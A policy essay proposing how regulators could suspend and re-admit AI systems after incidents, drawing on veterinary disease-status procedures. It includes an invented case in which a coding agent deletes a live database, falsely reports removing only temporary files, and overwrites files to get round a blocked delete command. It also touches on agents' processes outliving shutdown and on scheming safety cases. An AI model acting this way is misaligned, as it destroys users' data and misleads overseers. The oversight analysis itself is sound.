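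That is a serious gap, because deception is one of the best reasons to restrict a whole developer. An audit at today's standard would probably not have settled the doubts about Cruise's honesty. Until auditors can do more, regulators will need evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as customers' own records and reports from employees.

A company may also look for a lenient auditor. The proposal would standardise auditors' contracts, impose a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and make auditors disclose their financial ties. It also calls for research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

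### Which changes should end a clearance?

A clearance covers the system the regulator examined, but developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. If every change ended a clearance, though, a developer would need a new one even for a minor change such as a spelling correction.

*R-BED* (2026) suggests that the developer keep a register linking each piece of evidence to the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions, data and monitoring behind it. Each entry has a review date and, for the most serious risks, a list of events that would invalidate it. A change affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Depending on the size of the change, the developer might only record it, ask a person to review the evidence, or repeat the test.

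For a re-admitted model that used to delete files, the rules might be:

| Change | Effect on the clearance |
|---|---|
| Any further training of the model | Ends until the new version passes the same tests |
| A new tool that can alter or delete files | Ends for tasks that use the tool |
| New standing instructions | Continues if the model passes targeted tests first |
| Weaker monitoring | Ends if the clearance relied on monitored use |
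| A new kind of task or customer | Does not cover the new use until somebody reviews it |
| A new colour scheme in the app | None |

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Substantial changes require a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and assessed beforehand do not, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that new training data and changes to human oversight can also matter. A developer applying for re-admission could therefore list its planned updates, with a test for each. The regulator would have to reject vague entries such as "general improvements".

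A clearance can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, includes changes in people's behaviour among the things that can alter a system's risks. For a chatbot, that might mean users sharing a new jailbreak.

Clearance should not pass automatically to later models either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will stay under the dangerous level. This assumption may be reasonable for abilities that grow steadily, but it would be a poor rule after an incident, because a single round of training can bring back bad conduct.

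Small changes can also add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each new version with the one before. If each update raised the failure rate by 10 per cent, too little for the tests to detect, the rate after ten updates would be 2.6 times as high, although every comparison would have shown no problem. Developers should therefore also compare each version with the one that the regulator originally cleared.

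Urgent repairs need an exception. If developers had to wait for approval before blocking a newly discovered jailbreak, attackers could use it in the meantime. Developers should be able to tighten a safeguard at once and test the change afterwards, as long as they tell the regulator and can reverse it. Loosening a safeguard is rarely urgent, so it can wait until the tests are done.

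## What would a re-admission procedure for AI look like?

A government could re-admit AI systems through an eleven-step procedure, with each step based on a veterinary rule. The developer would report the fault and supply most of the evidence. A regulator would impose the restriction, and a separate panel of technical experts would decide when to lift it, as WOAH's Scientific Commission decides on disease-free status. No country has such a procedure, so the time limits would be guesses until one tried them.

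| Step | Veterinary rule behind it | Who acts | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | Notification within 24 hours | Developer | Which product failed, and how |
| 2. Standstill | Standstill on suspicion | Developer, then regulator | Which functions are off |
| 3. Tracing | Tracing infection back and forward | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Affected versions and number of customers |
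| 4. Scope | Public zone boundaries | Regulator | Exact limits, start date and conditions for return |
| 5. Partial return | Containment zone | Panel | Who may use the system, and what would end the arrangement |
| 6. Clean use | Waiting period with surveillance | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Sessions required and completed |
| 7. Dossier | Recovery questionnaire | Developer | A summary of the claims and evidence |
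| 8. Assessment | Scientific Commission's review, and the SPS Agreement's ban on undue delay | Panel | The decision and reasons, including for a refusal |
| 9. Full return | Status returns only once WOAH accepts the evidence | Panel | The version and uses it has cleared |
| 10. Reconfirmation | Yearly resubmission of evidence | Developer and an outside auditor | The result and summary figures |
| 11. Withdrawal | Loss of status after a failed recovery | Regulator | The reasons, and advice for customers |

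### Report and standstill

A country must notify WOAH within 24 hours of events such as the first appearance of a listed disease or its return after eradication. WOAH's *Notification of diseases and provision of epidemiological information* says countries should report finding a virus in an animal even if the animal shows no signs of illness. The country then sends weekly updates and a final report, and WOAH forwards the notifications to its other members.

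AI developers could follow the same timetable. The cause of a failure may still be unknown after one day, so the first report would only need to describe what happened and what the developer has switched off. The regulator would warn other developers, whose models might have the same weakness, but keep the details of a jailbreak confidential until developers had blocked it. Some companies already plan to share such warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by the chipmaker NVIDIA to tell other developers about severe hazards through its security bulletin.

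Under the Code, a farm with a suspected case stops moving animals before the laboratory confirms the disease. A developer would likewise switch off the dangerous function on suspicion, and the regulator would confirm, narrow or lift the suspension within three days. If the harm was unlikely to grow, the regulator could allow use to continue during a short investigation, as under the BSE rule.

Each developer would have to name someone with authority to stop a system. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading developer controls its internal coding agents. In those documents, they found an official who could authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce its use. Companies may have such a person without disclosing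 it, but a regulator needs to know whom to contact at any hour.

Stopping an AI agent can also be harder than closing a program. Carlucci and colleagues describe how programs the agent started may keep running after it stops, and a stored login may still work after the company has withdrawn the agent's permissions. A sudden stop can destroy data, for example if the agent has deleted an old file but not yet written its replacement. Developers should therefore practise shutdowns before they need one. NVIDIA's framework includes regular safety drills and the option of returning to an earlier version of a model, which helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

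### Tracing and scope

The developer would next search its records for earlier failures, warn affected customers and test connected models. The regulator would need direct access to those records, because a developer that finds fewer failures would get a narrower restriction.

The published scope would list the versions, functions and customers under restriction and give a start date, which for a faulty model would be its release date. For breaches other than outbreaks, WOAH instead starts a suspension on the day of the Scientific Commission's decision or the day the country confirms the breach, according to Kabore (2026), in *Standard Operating Procedures on the reconfirmation, suspension, recovery or withdrawal*, which deals with contagious bovine pleuropneumonia. A restriction for skipped safety tests could likewise start on the day the regulator confirmed the problem, since nobody may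 know when the skipping began.

The notice should also set out the tests and the amount of incident-free use required for return. Italy's list for ChatGPT did something similar, whereas California never told Cruise what evidence would be enough. If tracing later revealed a worse fault, the regulator could tighten the conditions, but it would have to publish its reasons.

### Partial return and clean use

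To restore part of its service, the developer would send the panel a short application describing the repair, the monitoring, and the repaired version's results on tests that the faulty version had failed. The restored service would be for customers who volunteered and could recover from another failure. As in a containment zone, a new failure of the same kind would end the arrangement automatically. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for a partial return.

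The regulator would set a minimum number of relevant sessions and a minimum number of days, and check the developer's count against its records. The developer would also have to remeasure how many failures its monitoring catches. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can behave differently overnight while the company's monitors remain tuned to the old one. A retrained model could cause the same problem.

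### Dossier, assessment and full return

The dossier would answer a standard questionnaire within a page limit, as a country's does. WOAH also requires the signature of the country's Delegate and contact details for the technical staff who prepared the dossier, so that assessors can question them quickly. A senior executive could sign for an AI developer, and the panel could speak directly to the engineers. The developer could apply shortly before the waiting period ended, as Germany did in 2025, so that the panel could start reading sooner.

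A 21-day deadline would be realistic, since six full-time reviewers could have completed the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case in about that time. The panel could pause the deadline once to request missing information, and would have to request it all at once.

Unlike WOAH, the panel should publish a summary of its reasons for refusing a system, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. If the panel approved a system's return, a public register would list the exact version, tools and uses it had cleared.

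### Reconfirmation and withdrawal

Countries reconfirm their disease-free status every year. A re-admitted AI system might need a check every three months in its first year, because developers change their systems more often.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how safety controls can weaken even when everyone does their job. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, and reviewers must check more code in the same time. The researchers suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to act on an alert, and the number and age of the exceptions. Developers would publish only summary figures and give the full data to an auditor, since the details could show an attacker where the gaps are.

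Some changes would require a check sooner. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes recertifying groups of AI agents that work together after any change to their model, instructions, resources or rules, though repeating only the affected tests would be less burdensome. A time limit alone is not enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises Google DeepMind for extending its safety case to "immediate successors" within four months without tying that limit to anything measurable.

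Countries usually have two years to recover their status, but six months might be enough for an AI model, which ages much faster. After that, the developer would have to apply as if for a new product. *AI Debris* (2026) argues for making the withdrawal of an AI system a formal process, in which somebody takes responsibility for the remaining risks, restores damaged data and repairs gaps in the service. The fault should also stay on the public register, and later models from the same family should have to pass the tests that the withdrawn model failed. Otherwise the developer could escape the procedure by renaming the model.

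### An invented example: a coding agent that destroys data

In this invented example, a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for its customers. A customer asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes a live database, then reports that it removed only temporary files.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The customer complains, and the developer blocks the agent from changing or deleting customers' data |
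| 1 | The developer notifies the regulator |
| 3 | The regulator publishes the scope: the current version and a smaller model distilled from it may write code but not touch live data |
| 12 | The developer finishes tracing, which reveals two earlier deletions, and retrains the agent |
| 14 | The panel approves a partial return for volunteers with tested backups |
| 19 | The developer submits its dossier |
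| 29 | The agent completes the required clean use |
| 40 | The panel approves full return, 21 days after receiving the dossier |

The regulator requires 95 per cent confidence that the agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 20,000 sessions. Only sessions in which the agent has permission to delete data count. In tests with planted records of deletions, monitoring caught 80 per cent of them. At the limit, the monitor would therefore detect a failure in 0.00005 × 0.8 = 0.00004 of sessions, or 1 in 25,000. The formula that vets use gives the number of clean sessions needed:

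**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00004) ≈ 75,000**

The agent would need about 75,000 relevant sessions, which takes 15 days at 5,000 a day. If monitoring caught only half the failures, it would need about 120,000 sessions, or 24 days. These figures assume that the sessions are independent, so a developer whose volunteers all gave the agent similar work would need more sessions.

Suppose the monitor detects another deletion on day 24, after 50,000 clean sessions. The partial return ends and the count goes back to zero. If the developer needs six days to find and fix the cause, the agent starts again on day 30 and finishes on day 45. The failure has delayed its return by 16 days, ten for the lost sessions and six for the repairs. A deletion that the monitor missed but a customer reported would have the same effect.

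Restarting the count is harsh because even a good system can fail by chance. The regulator could offer a longer test that allows one detected failure but requires 119,000 sessions, or 24 days. The developer would have to choose a test before the count began, because switching to the longer one after a failure would give a bad system two chances to pass.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failure in 75,000 sessions | Chance of passing with at most one in 119,000 |
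|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 1 million | 94% | Over 99% |

An agent exactly at the limit is equally likely to pass either test. But an agent ten times safer than the limit would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time and the longer one 8 per cent of the time. A developer confident in its repair might choose the shorter test anyway, to have the agent re-admitted nine days sooner.

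The developer must also change something before each new attempt. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, but if its developer could submit it unchanged ten times, the chance of passing at least once would be 40 per cent. The regulator should therefore ask the developer to explain each failure and provide evidence that the repair addressed it.

The volunteers risk losing data. An agent that still failed once in 20,000 sessions would destroy data about four times in 75,000. Tested backups make that risk tolerable, and the developer should pay for any losses.

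### How existing proposals compare

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to proposing a rule for return. If a model causes losses while its capabilities exceed its safeguards, they would have the company halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. The model could resume work only after the company had validated the safeguards against the capability the model had demonstrated. If the records showed that the coding agent had once got round a missing delete command by writing a program to overwrite files, a repair that only blocked the delete command would fail validation. The rule does not specify who validates the safeguards or how much evidence is enough, and a model may be capable of more than it has shown.

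*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage and proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the escalation system's scope. They escalate immediately if the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, even if nobody has yet been harmed. For other incidents, they consider whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, whether the incident was a near miss, and whether the harm is severe, irreversible or crosses borders. They then decide whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it.

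The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Because they grouped related incidents, a series of sexualised images made with Grok met the threshold, though a single image might not have. Grouping would also help with the coding agent, because three deletions with one cause are stronger grounds for a restriction than three unrelated complaints. The criteria do not cover what happens after escalation.

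Gomez and colleagues also identify harms with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This does not mean ChatGPT caused those problems. A standstill and a count of clean sessions would make little sense for harms of this kind, so the researchers suggest monitoring how common they are and acting when the rate rises abnormally.

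A country where foot-and-mouth disease is still present can ask WOAH to endorse its official control programme. WOAH's *Procedures for official recognition of animal health status* allows the organisation to withdraw the endorsement if the country misses the programme's deadlines or targets, or if the disease increases beyond what the programme can handle. An AI regulator could similarly let a chatbot stay in use while its developer worked towards published targets for reducing harm.

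*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates that show whether an AI system may operate in a given place and for a given purpose. Assessors score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and how easily others can audit it. In high-risk uses, the system must reach the required score on all five, so excellent performance cannot make up for a missing off switch. The formula is flawed as written because it defines risk as expected harm but requires a high score to pass, so the scale must be meant to run the other way.

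Each certificate has an expiry date and may carry conditions such as a human veto. The authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change outside the approved use, a change in the required scores, or the discovery of inaccurate evidence. Revocations appear in a public log, so a hospital could check a system's status before using it. A log like this would suit the register of re-admitted systems. The certificate also refers to a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence, which would reveal any later alteration, but not whether the evidence was true or whether the developer left out its worst test results. The proposal doesn't include a way for a system to regain certification after revocation.

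### Would the model be obsolete before it returned?

About three months after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic was already reporting tests of a successor, so a year-long procedure would be pointless for many models. The coding agent's 40 days are more reasonable, though still more than twice as long as the US restrictions on Fable 5. Most of those days go to repairing the agent, collecting evidence and assessing it. A regulator could shorten the assessment for a minor fault, but it couldn't shorten the period of clean use without accepting more uncertainty or finding more volunteers.

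If the developer preferred to release a successor, the tests that the old version failed, the records of its failures and the measurements of the monitoring would still be useful in assessing the new version.

### Would strict rules discourage reporting?

Developers, like farmers, may lose less by keeping an incident quiet than by reporting it. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers are usually the only people who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm.

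*AI Debris* argues that reporting in aviation works only because those who report have legal protection from some kinds of liability. Without similar protection, the organisations that adopt a formal procedure for withdrawing AI systems will be those with the least to hide. A government could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence for a fine, while still letting customers claim compensation for their losses. It could also allow partial return sooner for developers that report promptly, and refuse it to those that hide a fault.

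To find a fault that only three engineers know about, the regulator would also need random checks of developers' records and protection for staff who come forward.

### Could a regulator use delay as a political weapon?

When a government gives no details of its concern, as Anthropic reported in June 2026, the company can't prepare a reply, and the public can't tell whether the government is being cautious or hostile. Published conditions, a separate panel and a deadline would make an arbitrary restriction easier to recognise and challenge in court.

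The procedure also needs a rule for when the panel misses a deadline. If the restriction continued, an unfriendly government could keep a model restricted by understaffing the panel, but if it lapsed, an overworked panel could release a dangerous model by accident. A sensible compromise would be to let the restriction lapse when the possible harm is limited and reversible, as with the coding agent and its backed-up data. For more dangerous faults, the restriction would stay, but a court would have to hear the case within days.

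The government might also refuse to appoint new panel members, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. To prevent this from emptying the panel, existing members could stay in office until their replacements arrived. The government could still use another law, such as export controls, to restrict the same model. To prevent that, the legislature would have to make the procedure binding on the whole government, and it might well insist on an exception for national security.

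### What about the people who rely on the system?

Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the US government to reverse the Fable 5 ban because it took a useful tool away from people defending computer systems. They had a point, but Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools can help attackers.

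When the fault is a failed safeguard, the regulator could exempt vetted defenders from the start, instead of waiting two weeks as it did with Mythos 5. The exemption should cover small firms and foreign organisations that meet the same security conditions, since attackers target them too.

The regulator should also consider what users will switch to when it restricts a system. Stan reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap left by Fable 5. A restriction may increase the danger if customers move to a substitute with weaker safeguards. The regulator could compare the likely substitutes before deciding how much to restrict, and leave low-risk functions running.

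Some users cannot switch to another model. A hospital that has built its appointment system around one model may face serious disruption when it loses access to it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a company should never become so dependent on an AI system that it cannot shut the system down safely. Regulators could require essential services to have a tested fallback, which would also protect them from ordinary technical failures.

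### Who would run it, and would other countries accept the result?

Creating an AI equivalent of WOAH could take many years. A country could start with its own regulator and a panel that includes experts from other countries' AI safety institutes. Foreign experts would make the panel's decisions more credible abroad, although governments might refuse to share classified evidence with them.

Saparning suggests starting with insurers, which could refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate. This would not require a new international organisation, and a hospital would probably hesitate to use an uninsured AI system. But insurers care about the claims they may have to pay, so they would have little reason to worry about harm for which nobody could sue their customers, or about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Saparning hopes that international bodies will arrange for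 countries to recognise one another's certificates from 2029, which seems optimistic because the national systems do not exist yet.

Other governments could keep their own restrictions, as China did with Brazilian chicken in 2025. To avoid such disputes, WOAH advises trading partners to agree on the necessary measures before an outbreak. AI regulators could also agree in advance on a common dossier, on which sessions count as relevant, and on access to one another's test results.

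Countries would not have to agree on how much risk to accept. Suppose a second country required the coding agent to fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. With the same monitoring, that country would need about 375,000 clean sessions, or 75 days at 5,000 a day. But it could count the 75,000 already collected in the first country. If the first country fully re-admitted the agent and relevant use there rose to 50,000 sessions a day, the remaining 300,000 would take six days.

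The second country would still have to check that those sessions resembled its own, because its customers might use different languages, software or safeguards. *Institutional Red-Teaming* similarly advises other organisations to repeat its test procedure in their own settings rather than rely on the original numbers. A small country could do this with a few hundred targeted tests and use the larger country's records as evidence that failures were rare in ordinary use.
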